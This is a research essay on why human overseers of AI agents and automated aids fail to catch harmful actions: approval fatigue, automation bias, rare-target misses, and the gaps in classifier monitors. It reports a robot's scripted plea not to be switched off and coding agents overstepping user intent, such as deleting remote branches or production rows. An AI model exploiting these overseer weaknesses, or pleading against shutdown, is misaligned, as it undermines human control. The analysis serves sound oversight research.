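With GPT-3, trustworthiness ratings in the caring and manipulative groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The warning lowered trustworthiness by about 0.4 compared with the neutral description, but it hardly affected people's ratings of the advice or their willingness to recommend the chatbot. Evidently, people can suspect a system's motives a little and still think it useful.

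With ELIZA, the descriptions made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Participants found it repetitive and often nonsensical, whatever they had read about it. They may still have taken the descriptions into account, because even someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly might have given much the same answers. Suppose one person starts out 80% confident that a chatbot is competent and another 50%, and both then have a conversation that is 100 times as likely with an incompetent chatbot as with a competent one. Their confidence falls to about 4% and 1%, so the 30-point gap shrinks to 3 points even though both gave their prior beliefs full weight. Descriptions can therefore affect people's judgements most when a system's behaviour is ambiguous, as it is with a fluent chatbot or a coding agent whose commands nearly always look reasonable.

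There is less evidence that the warning changed what people did. Conversations with GPT-3 were about equally long in all three groups, though participants knew roughly how long they were meant to talk. When people came to think GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and GPT-3's grew more negative over the conversation. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues grouped these people by what they came to believe, not by what they had read, so some may have turned negative because they believed the warning, and others may have believed it because the conversation went badly.

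The chatbot's behaviour also varied somewhat, because GPT-3's replies depend on what the user types. A hostile user will get different replies from a friendly one. Pataranutaporn told MIT News that when people change their behaviour, "that changes the AI, as well." Any experiment with a responsive system has this problem. If a suspicious developer gives her coding agent curt, restrictive instructions, the agent will run different commands than it would for a trusting colleague, and her later interventions will reflect both her suspicion and those commands.

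#### Help that was not there

In studies of placebo effects, researchers avoid this problem by telling people that an AI is helping them with a task when there is no AI, so any effect must come from expectation. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch and colleagues analysed data from 255 people who solved 20 word puzzles online. Some read that the difficulty would adapt to their mistakes, and others that an AI would adapt it to their heart rate and facial expressions, observed through a webcam. A control group read that the difficulty would not adapt, which was true for everyone.

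People told that the puzzles would adapt to their mistakes had higher expectations of their own performance than the control group did (a correlation of 0.24 between description and expectation), and afterwards they still rated their performance higher (0.17). The more elaborate story about the webcam had no significant effect on either judgement, so a favourable description doesn't reliably raise expectations.

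Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, tested the effect of an unfavourable description. They told 33 people that an AI system had worsened users' performance and raised their stress, and that it was unreliable and risky. They told another 31 that it had improved performance and reduced stress, and that it was safe. Each person then did 400 quick trials of telling similar letters apart, half of them with the supposed AI switched on. The system supposedly adjusted the pace of the task to the person's stress, which electrodes on one hand appeared to monitor.

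Both groups expected to do better with the AI, including the people who had just read that it made users worse. Both also did slightly better when they thought it was on, and, based on a statistical model of their decisions, they seemed to take in information faster. The groups were large enough to reliably detect only a fairly large difference between the descriptions, at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a modest effect. However, in an online study with 95 people, the negative description also left expectations unchanged.

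These participants were judging whether a system would help them, not whether it would do harm, and they had nothing to supervise. Still, the result is relevant to warnings about AI agents. If an experimenter tells overseers that an agent is dangerous and they intervene no more often, the overseers may have believed the warning but ignored it, or they may never have believed it. A company faces the same uncertainty when it adds a warning to its product and users don't change their behavior.

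### A robot that asks to stay on

Some influences on an overseer have nothing to do with how dangerous a system is. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann and colleagues had people complete tasks with a small humanoid robot and then gave them the chance to switch it off. For about half of them, the robot played a scripted plea not to be switched off, and 13 of the 43 people who heard it left the robot on.

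The plea was a cue, meaning a feature of the situation that prompts a response whether or not it carries information about harm. The researchers wrote it beforehand and chose at random who would hear it, so it carried no information about what the robot would do if it stayed on. The robot was equally harmless in both groups. Leaving it on was not a miss, because there was no harmful action to stop.

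Under the earlier decision rule, the plea gave people no reason to change p, their estimate of the probability of harm, but it could make switching the system off feel unkind. That would raise C_false, how bad a false alarm seems. Suppose that before the plea a miss seems 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which again puts the threshold at about 2%. If sympathy makes a false alarm seem ten times as bad as before, the threshold rises to 10 / (10 + 50), or about 17%. An overseer who saw a 5% chance of harm would stop the system before the plea but leave it running afterwards, even though the perceived threat had not changed.

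In the Corion experiments, describing the agent as autonomous made AI seem more harmful to participants, but it also made them agree more strongly that robots and AIs deserve respectful treatment. In the first experiment, the effect on support for respectful treatment was larger (0.44 standard deviations) than the effect on perceived harm (0.28). Pauketat and colleagues did not test whether participants who agreed more strongly would hesitate to turn a system off. If they would, describing an agent as autonomous could make an overseer both more afraid of it and more reluctant to stop it. These effects could offset each other, so the number of times she intervenes might not change.

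Outside the laboratory, a plea might carry information. If a coding agent objected to being stopped and nobody had scripted the objection, the developer would have some reason to ask why, and perhaps to raise her estimate of p. Sympathy would then discourage her from intervening even though the evidence gave her more reason to.

### The experiment that would settle more

None of these experiments both told overseers that an AI agent might be malicious or misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users don't want, and varied how often the agent did harm. Doing both would be the most direct way to test whether supervision depends on what people believe about an agent or on how it behaves. Körber and colleagues gave drivers a real need to intervene, but every driver met the same three situations. Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied both the description and the system, and found that the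 description mattered only for the better chatbot, GPT-3. But GPT-3 and the other chatbot, ELIZA, differ in competence, not in how much harm they do, and the participants had nothing to approve or block.

Such an experiment might also have to be large. Horowitz and Kahn's sentence about testing changed their participants' answers only from roughly 23% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small in the rate of intervention, researchers would need about 10,000 independent decisions in each group. They would need about 300 to detect a change of ten percentage points. Several decisions by the same person are not fully independent, so having each overseer review more commands is not equivalent to recruiting more overseers. If only one command in a hundred were harmful, 10,000 decisions would include just 100 chances to observe a miss. The designers would probably have to make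 harmful commands much more common than in ordinary use, and overseers who noticed this would have good reason to change their beliefs during the experiment.

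## How far do overseers revise their beliefs after watching a system?

In the experiments above, descriptions of a system mostly had small effects on what people did, except when they came with a practice drive. Changes in how well a system performs have larger effects. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined the results of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, with an automated aid for one of them. The aid either raised an alarm or stayed silent, much as a monitor might flag a coding agent's command or let it pass. People could follow the aid without looking further, ignore it or, in some studies, check the underlying information themselves.

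Schuler measured reliability separately for alarms and for silence. An aid's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that point to a real problem, and its negative predictive value is the share of its silences in which there is no problem. The table shows how people's responses changed as the relevant value rose.

| Response | Average rate | Change for each 10-point rise in reliability | Articles |
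|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an alarm without checking | 44% | +7.4 points | 12 |
| Checked after an alarm | 59% | −5.2 points | 3 |
| Accepted silence without checking | 60% | +8.9 points | 9 |
| Checked during silence | 35% | −9.0 points | 2 |

People respond strongly to the measured reliability of alarms. When the share of alarms that are real falls from 90% to 50%, people on average follow alarms without checking about 30 percentage points less often. The results on checking are much less certain because each comes from only two or three articles.

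The meta-analysis gives little evidence about what makes the response stronger or weaker. Schuler found no significant difference between alarms and silence in how steeply following rose with reliability. Checking seemed to depend more on reliability when the aid was silent, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.08). He treated the other differences between the studies, such as workload, as random noise.

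A slope of 0.74 also doesn't mean that people give the evidence 74% of the weight it deserves. Under the decision rule described earlier, an overseer who cannot check should follow every alarm once the chance of a real problem passes her threshold, and none below it. A gradual response looks more like probability matching, in which people follow about 70% of alarms if 70% are real. If both kinds of error are equally bad, matching is worse than following every alarm, because it gives the right response 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) rather than 70%. But the average response can also be gradual if each person switches abruptly but at a different threshold.

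People may also adjust slowly. Schuler describes two experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which participants classified vessels with an automated aid. In the 2022 experiment, people whose aid improved from 55% to 95% reliability slowly increased their use of it, while people whose aid deteriorated from 95% to 55% reduced their use by more. In the 2023 experiment, people at first used the aid too little and were slow to change. Overseers who behaved like these participants would lose confidence in a system faster than they gained it.

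With enough experience, people may set aside what they heard at the start. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), whose study Schuler also reviews, gave participants statements that made an aid sound better or worse than it was. The aid was right 75% of the time. Participants then used it over two or four days, and the statements made no difference to how often they followed it. Experience may have replaced the false expectations, or participants may never have believed the statements.

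These studies show that people's responses change with a system's performance, but do not establish that perceived threat does too. The aids only gave advice in laboratory tasks and could not cause damage themselves.

### After a visible error

According to a theory called the perfect automation schema, people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so they lose trust sharply when one fails. They are more forgiving of other people because they expect people to make mistakes.

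A sharp loss of trust can be reasonable. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that an agent gets one command in 1,000 wrong, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it gets one in 20 wrong. A mistake is 50 times as likely at the higher error rate, so after seeing one, she should raise the probability of that rate from 10% to about 85%. She loses much more confidence than a colleague who had expected one mistake in 20 all along, because she started with more and the mistake gives him no reason to change his mind.

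Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people often replace statistical forecasts with less accurate human ones. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the future forecasts of an algorithm or of a person. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the human forecaster.

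Dietvorst and colleagues report that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. An overseer who reacted this way might take work back from an agent that makes fewer mistakes than she does. However, the participants were choosing which forecaster to bet money on, not deciding whether a particular action was dangerous.

Later evidence casts doubt on the idea that people lose trust in machines faster than in humans. In three experiments with 823 participants in total, people decided on loans, assessed simulated X-ray images, or estimated how reactive the contents of chemical containers were. They received recommendations that supposedly came from a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision support system, and half of the participants saw one obviously wrong recommendation. The error made participants rate their adviser as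 less reliable in all three tasks, but it did not reduce trust in the machines more than trust in the human.

The loss of trust was also fairly small in the loan task, where average trust was 77.7 among people who saw the error and 81.5 among those who did not. Participants did not seem to expect perfection either. In the X-ray task, they estimated their adviser's reliability at 77% on average, although it was actually 90% or 100%. They trusted the human expert more than either machine, whether or not they saw an error. Presenting the human as an expert may have contributed to this, since people's willingness to abandon a machine probably depends on how good they think the alternative is.

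An error's timing and severity can also affect trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images with an AI classifier's verdict on each. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. The classifier made no mistakes for some participants, but for the rest it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point in between. An earlier group of raters had judged which of these mistakes would be severe.

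Participants then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a mild error in the same place. One participant said the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." But trust was only slightly lower after late errors than after early ones when averaged over severe and mild errors (3.01 against 3.11). The significant differences between individual conditions were all in the military setting. The evidence that timing and severity interact weakened when Freel and colleagues left out the participants who saw no error (p = 0.08).

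If a classifier's error rate is constant, one mistake in 14 is equally informative wherever it occurs. A late mistake deserves more weight if the system might be getting worse, for example after an update. The participants rated their trust immediately after the last image, when a late mistake was still fresh in their minds, so the experiment can't show how long its effect would last. They also didn't have to decide whether to keep using the classifier.

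### People who followed a robot that had gone wrong

Seeing a system fail doesn't always stop people from relying on it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a meeting room. For half of the 26 participants in the main experiment, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. While the participant was in the meeting room, the experimenters filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, and a fire alarm went off. The robot now pointed towards a back exit, away from the door the participant had come in through.

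All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it go wrong. In a small additional test, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it get lost, a group as small as 13 would contain no refusals about 5% of the time. Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment also can't show whether the earlier failure weakened trust too little to change what people did.

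The participants may have had reasons to discount the failure. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room might still have a correct evacuation route in its memory, and people in an experiment may assume that nobody will let them come to harm. But they already knew one way out, so even a little doubt about the robot would have been reason to prefer that exit. Unlike the people in *Algorithm Aversion*, who could calmly compare two forecasters, these participants had to act at once. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' study also followed collision advice more often under time pressure.

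A robot's explanations can further increase people's reliance on it during an emergency. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an emergency in which a robot's directions differed from the movement of a crowd of animated characters. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. Following it would help them if the robot was right and the crowd was wrong, but a persuasive explanation from a mistaken robot would lead to more misses.

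### When harm becomes rare

Overseers of a working system usually face long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, and these stretches can change how they respond. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked observers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, observers missed 7% of the tools. When only one in 100 did, they missed 30%. They had learned to answer "no" quickly, often giving up in less time than they normally needed to find a tool.

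Observers may have missed some of these targets because they pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that observers missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. Wolfe's group later showed that observers with this option still often missed some kinds of rare target. A developer who approves a command by reflex may realise her mistake a second later, but by then the command may have run.

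The result suggests that a developer who has seen hundreds of harmless scripts from a coding agent will stop reading the next one too early. She may never reach a `git reset --hard` on line 40, even though she could explain the danger if someone pointed it out.

In one experiment in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people judged whether computer-generated faces, shown one at a time, were threatening. When the experimenters gradually made threatening faces rarer for some participants, those participants began to call faces threatening that they had earlier considered harmless. The same thing happened when people judged whether dots were blue and whether research proposals were unethical. With the dots, it happened even when the experimenters warned people about the change or paid them to be consistent.

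A developer who judged commands this way would count more of them as dangerous as truly dangerous ones became rare. After a month without trouble, she might refuse to let the agent delete a temporary file, though she would have readily approved this when the agent was also trying to delete databases. The threat she perceived would then stay high even though the measured threat had fallen.

The two effects are opposite partly because the tasks were difficult in different ways. The tools were hard to find but easy to recognise, so observers who expected to find nothing saved time by stopping their search early. Classifying the faces was hard even though they were in plain view, and borderline faces looked more threatening by comparison as the faces around them became more harmless.

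In signal detection theory, a person's criterion is how strong the evidence must be before they say "yes." If the costs of errors stay the same, the criterion should rise as harm becomes rarer. When the share of harmful cases drops from 50% to 1%, for example, the odds of harm fall from 1:1 to 1:99, so justifying the same intervention takes evidence 99 times as strong. People searching for rare targets do raise their criterion, although ending a search early also leaves them with less evidence. But people judging increasingly harmless faces lower theirs, which is the wrong direction unless they take "threatening" to mean threatening compared with the other faces.

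One overseer could show both effects, missing a destructive line in a long script and refusing a harmless command that she can see in full. Her misses and false alarms would both rise, but her total number of interventions might not change.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which gives little sign that they are starting to count more commands as dangerous. But this rate is an average over all users, and most of the commands may be plainly harmless. Users could therefore have become much more likely to reject borderline commands without lowering the average much.

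#### Alarms that keep being wrong

Long exposure to false alarms can change how people respond to a warning, even a correct one. In a laboratory experiment described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned participants that they would receive an electric shock, then cancelled the threat. When he repeated the warning, their physical fear response was weaker. The experiment measured fear more directly than most studies of automation do, but the participants could do nothing to prevent the shock.

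Manzey and colleagues (2014) tested how people respond to unreliable alarms in four experiments that Schuler summarises. Participants supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing another task, with an alarm that was right between 10% and 90% of the time. When they could not check an alarm, many ignored most of the alarms from an unreliable system. In the second experiment they could check, and they ignored far fewer. This held when checking took more effort, but people went back to ignoring alarms when the other task became more demanding.

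Only about 9% of the alerts from the coding-agent monitor described earlier would be real, but a developer would still be wrong to ignore one, because 9% is well above her threshold of about 2%. That threshold assumes a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were only five times as bad, her threshold would be about 17%, and ignoring the alert would make sense. People who dismiss alarms because most are false may be judging the alarm's accuracy correctly but neglecting how bad a miss would be.

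False alarms could also counteract the tendency to count more things as threats. The developer may start to find harmless commands suspicious, but also learn from her monitor's false alarms that suspicion is usually misplaced. No simple rule predicts which effect will be stronger. It would depend on whether she is judging the commands herself or responding to someone else's alerts, and on how easily she can check.

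### What changes as people use a coding agent

Anthropic's February 2026 figures on Claude Code, which come from use outside the laboratory, show that users approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience. The company suggests that new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action before it runs, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

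The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Whether that is enough supervision depends on how many of those turns needed interrupting.

The change in approval mode could fully explain the rise in interruptions only if users interrupted far more often in automatic sessions than in others. Suppose the interruption rate in each mode is fixed, and experience changes only how many sessions are automatic. For the average to go from 5% to 9% of turns as automatic sessions go from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the rest. The real gap may be smaller, in which case experienced users are also interrupting more in at least one mode.

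They might do so because they know better when the agent needs help. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in success that the company could verify from evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. Novices also abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without writing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

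But expertise in that study meant knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. Anthropic also used a model to rate expertise, partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. Users who steered well would therefore be more likely to be rated as experts, so part of the link between expertise and good steering comes from how expertise was measured.

The rise in interruptions could also happen without better judgement. Experienced users may give the agent longer pieces of work, and so have more opportunities to interrupt each one. In the expertise study, a typical expert's prompt led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. If users had the same chance of interrupting after each action, and interrupted 5% of turns with five actions, they would interrupt about 12% of turns with 12 actions. Counting interruptions per action,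 or per minute of work, would test this explanation.

Habit is a better explanation for the rise in automatic approval than for the rise in interruptions. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In its test with a planted dangerous command, testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People tired of prompts have a reason to turn them off, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Fatigue alone would not lead them to interrupt more often afterwards, although they might still interrupt an agent that is slow or stuck.

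Product design probably contributed too, because manual review was the default and some people took time to find and change the setting. A user who had always wanted automatic approval but found the setting late would look the same in the records as one who had slowly come to trust the agent.

Changes in the work could raise both numbers. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users interrupted more on complex tasks, and approving every step is less practical when there are many steps. In requests that other companies' software sent to Anthropic's models, 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, but 67% did on the most complex. The complex tasks included finding unknown security flaws, so people were not simply supervising more closely when more could go wrong.

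The mix of tasks in Claude Code changed between October 2025 and April 2026. According to Anthropic, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%. These figures cover all users together, so they don't show whether individual users changed their tasks as they gained experience. But a user's 750th session comes later than their tenth, so comparisons by experience also partly compare earlier months with later ones, when tasks were different and models were newer.

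Selection may matter even more. The February figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day for five months. People who use a coding agent that heavily are unlikely to be typical of new users. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If the first group are about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the users who get there, and the average rate of automatic approval will double without anyone revising their beliefs. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from people changing.

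Other figures suggest that people adjust gradually. From October 2025 to January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases. Jumps would have been more likely if users had quickly matched their reliance to each new model's ability. The smooth rise resembles the slow adjustment in Hutchinson and colleagues' experiments, although product improvements and more ambitious tasks could also have caused it.

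The company's own staff provide the clearest case of interventions falling as performance improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have stepped in less because they had come to expect good work, or because the agent made fewer mistakes, which would have reduced interventions even if nobody's opinion of it had changed.

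## Why do overseers approve harmful actions that are in front of them?

Overseers can sensibly intervene less often as an agent improves, as long as they still stop the harmful actions that remain. Experiments on automation bias suggest that they often don't, even when the harmful action is on the screen and they have full authority to refuse it.

### From a good record to an unread command

In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed people's failure to catch automation errors mainly to attention. People watch a reliable system less closely, especially when they have other tasks to do, and they use its output as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence themselves. The review found these problems in both experts and novices, and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

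The developer from the earlier example might go through the whole process in a minute. She answers email while her agent works, because it has rarely needed her. The agent then asks to run `git reset --hard` and says it is returning the project to a clean state. She relies on this message instead of running `git status` to check for uncommitted work. A list of changed files appears beside the prompt, but she looks at it without taking it in, or assumes the files are temporary. To check, she would have to leave her email and remember what she changed that afternoon, but she can approve the command by pressing one key.

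In an early demonstration, published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the simulated flight task described above. Students missed events that their aid failed to announce and followed directives that accurate gauges contradicted.

An overseer can skip a check without being biased. If a developer thinks only one command in 10,000 would destroy her afternoon's work, even a ten-second check takes more time than it saves on average. She is biased only if she had good reason to know the agent was more dangerous than she thought, or if she would have checked had she thought about it.

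An overseer can approve a harmful command because she judged it safe or because she didn't evaluate it at all. Better evidence about the agent's record might help if she misjudged the command, but it would do little if she never evaluated it. A log of her approvals looks the same in both cases.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's August 2026 planted-command study comes closest to the developer's situation. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (14%) refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

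The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The two rates should have been about the same if testers had refused at random, so at least some testers must have been reading the commands. The commands the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise as harmful.

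Approval fatigue that built up during a session explains few of the misses. Refusals of dangerous commands fell from about 17% to about 5% during a session, which fits approval fatigue, but testers approved about 83% of these commands even early on. If they had stayed that alert throughout, the overall miss rate would have been 83% instead of 86%. Some testers may, however, have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other work.

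The study didn't measure what testers believed, so it can't distinguish low perceived threat from inattention among those who approved the command. Perhaps only one tester in seven read the command and all of those readers refused it, or perhaps every tester read it but only one in seven thought it dangerous enough to refuse. Either would produce roughly 143 refusals. Asking testers what the command would have done, just after they approved it, could have helped to separate the two explanations.

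Knowing how often the same testers refused harmless prompts would also help explain the decline. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If testers refused harmless prompts at that rate throughout, their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.9 early in a session to 0.2 late in it, which would suggest that they had stopped reading. But if their refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 3% to about 0.5%, their sensitivity did not change. They would have needed a stronger impression of danger before refusing, perhaps because they wanted to finish or had come to think the agent was safe.

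#### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers were not risking their own work, and each refusal might have slowed them down. Under the decision rule, someone who loses nothing by missing a harmful action should approve everything.

Overseers' expertise and stake in a task may affect how prone they are to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found the bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies in which experts did a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on tasks that suited them. Nobody assigned the tasks or the experts at random across these studies, so expertise and motivation could each explain the difference.

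The developer has more to lose than the testers did and might refuse more often, but some harmful actions still seem to get through manual approval in real projects. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated classifier.

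These percentages describe flagged sessions, not ordinary use, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work from those who didn't. Users may also never have seen some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions, because many had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

The company also used these comparisons to justify a change to its product. An earlier Anthropic post was more cautious. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and called the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The planted-command study compares the classifier with people who mostly did not review carefully, so it does not show how well a careful reviewer would do.

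#### Why people approve commands and reject plans

Anthropic reported in an earlier post that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in its August figures the rate was 97%. If the company counted both rates the same way, the share of prompts that users refused more than halved. But if most commands are harmless, even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users evidently read plans, which describe what the agent intends to do before it starts, closely enough to object to many of them. A belief that the agent is always right can't easily explain this, because users who held it would approve the plans as well as the commands.

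Plans do differ from commands in other ways. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, even if she sees no danger in it. Plans are written for people to read, and they arrive before the agent has done any work that a rejection would waste. Commands may arrive by the dozen while she is doing something else, and many are hard to interpret without knowing what they will affect. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it started deleting branches on the remote server. The deletion looks like what the user asked for unless she notices the word "remote" and remembers that her colleagues use those branches.

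### Checking without finding the fault

An overseer can also look for problems and still miss a harmful action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the researchers' checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

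Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had still done some checking. In one task the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues' counts for each stage of checking show how the 43 misses happened.

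| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Ran only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, participants accepted the system's output without looking for evidence about the particular requirements of the task. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code instead of checking it themselves. Participants ignored evidence they had in front of them in only five cases. Parasuraman and Manzey's account covers both kinds of failure.

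Skill probably mattered as well as effort. A person who doesn't know that refunds need testing can pay close attention and still miss the fault. Beginners in Python caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

#### Confidence before and after

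Participants were about as confident after catching the defect as after missing it, with average ratings of 4.30 and 4.12 in the first round of three tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that confidence gives little warning of a miss. This is true of confidence at the end of a task, but by then participants who had found and fixed a defect had good reason to feel confident. The ratings don't measure how likely participants thought a defect was when they decided how hard to look.

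Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though they must have spent some of that time repairing it.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. In the second round, participants caught 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may have contributed, but one participant said that failing a task that had seemed fine "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

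A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and across all tasks participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. If the pattern is real, people lost most of their added alertness after one success. The earlier example of a developer who expects one error in 1,000 shows that a failure can justify a large loss of confidence, and a single correct result afterwards should restore very little of it.

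These tasks were short, and the defects put nobody's work at risk. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and so didn't seem to need as much effort. Like other studies of wrong answers, this one is evidence only by analogy about how overseers miss harmful actions.

### Liking AI and avoiding effort

*Looks Fine to Me* measured confidence after the work, whereas *Bias in the Loop* (2025) measured people's attitudes a week before they started, in a survey that seemed unrelated to the task. The 2,784 participants then copied greenhouse gas emissions from ten tables in company reports. For each table, they saw a suggested figure labelled as coming from an AI and could compare it with the table. Experts had already worked out the correct answers.

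According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had more favourable attitudes to AI or if a correction took extra effort.

Participants took the survey before the task, so the task can't have shaped the attitudes they reported. The survey is therefore better evidence that beliefs affect oversight than a questionnaire given afterwards would be. Still, the researchers could not assign attitudes to people, and those who liked AI may have been less careful for other reasons. Liking AI also doesn't always mean seeing little threat from it, since someone may like AI because it is convenient and still expect it to make mistakes.

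The effort of refusing can affect what overseers approve without changing what they believe. If two people both suspect that a figure is wrong, the one who would have to do more work to correct it may let it stand. An agent's user who refuses a command may have to explain the refusal, wait for another attempt and read that too. A product that makes refusal laborious could therefore lead users to approve more harmful actions, even when they notice the danger.

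### When the stakes are in plain view

If people approve bad outputs only because nothing seems to depend on them, they should be more careful with more serious tasks. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

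The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 students and in 67% of cases in an online experiment with 423 adults. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answers. Participants reversed both right and wrong first answers, though they were somewhat less likely to reverse right ones. The robot's disagreement still reduced accuracy from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online.

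Inattention is a poor explanation here, because participants had just made a judgement of their own and then had to confront a different one. Belief explains more. Suppose a participant is right with probability a and the robot, judging independently, is right with probability q. After they disagree, the odds that she is the one who is right are

[a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − q) / q].

A participant should switch to the robot's answer whenever she thinks the robot is more accurate than she is. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so switching made sense given what they believed. But they were wrong to believe the robot was better than they were, because its answers were random.

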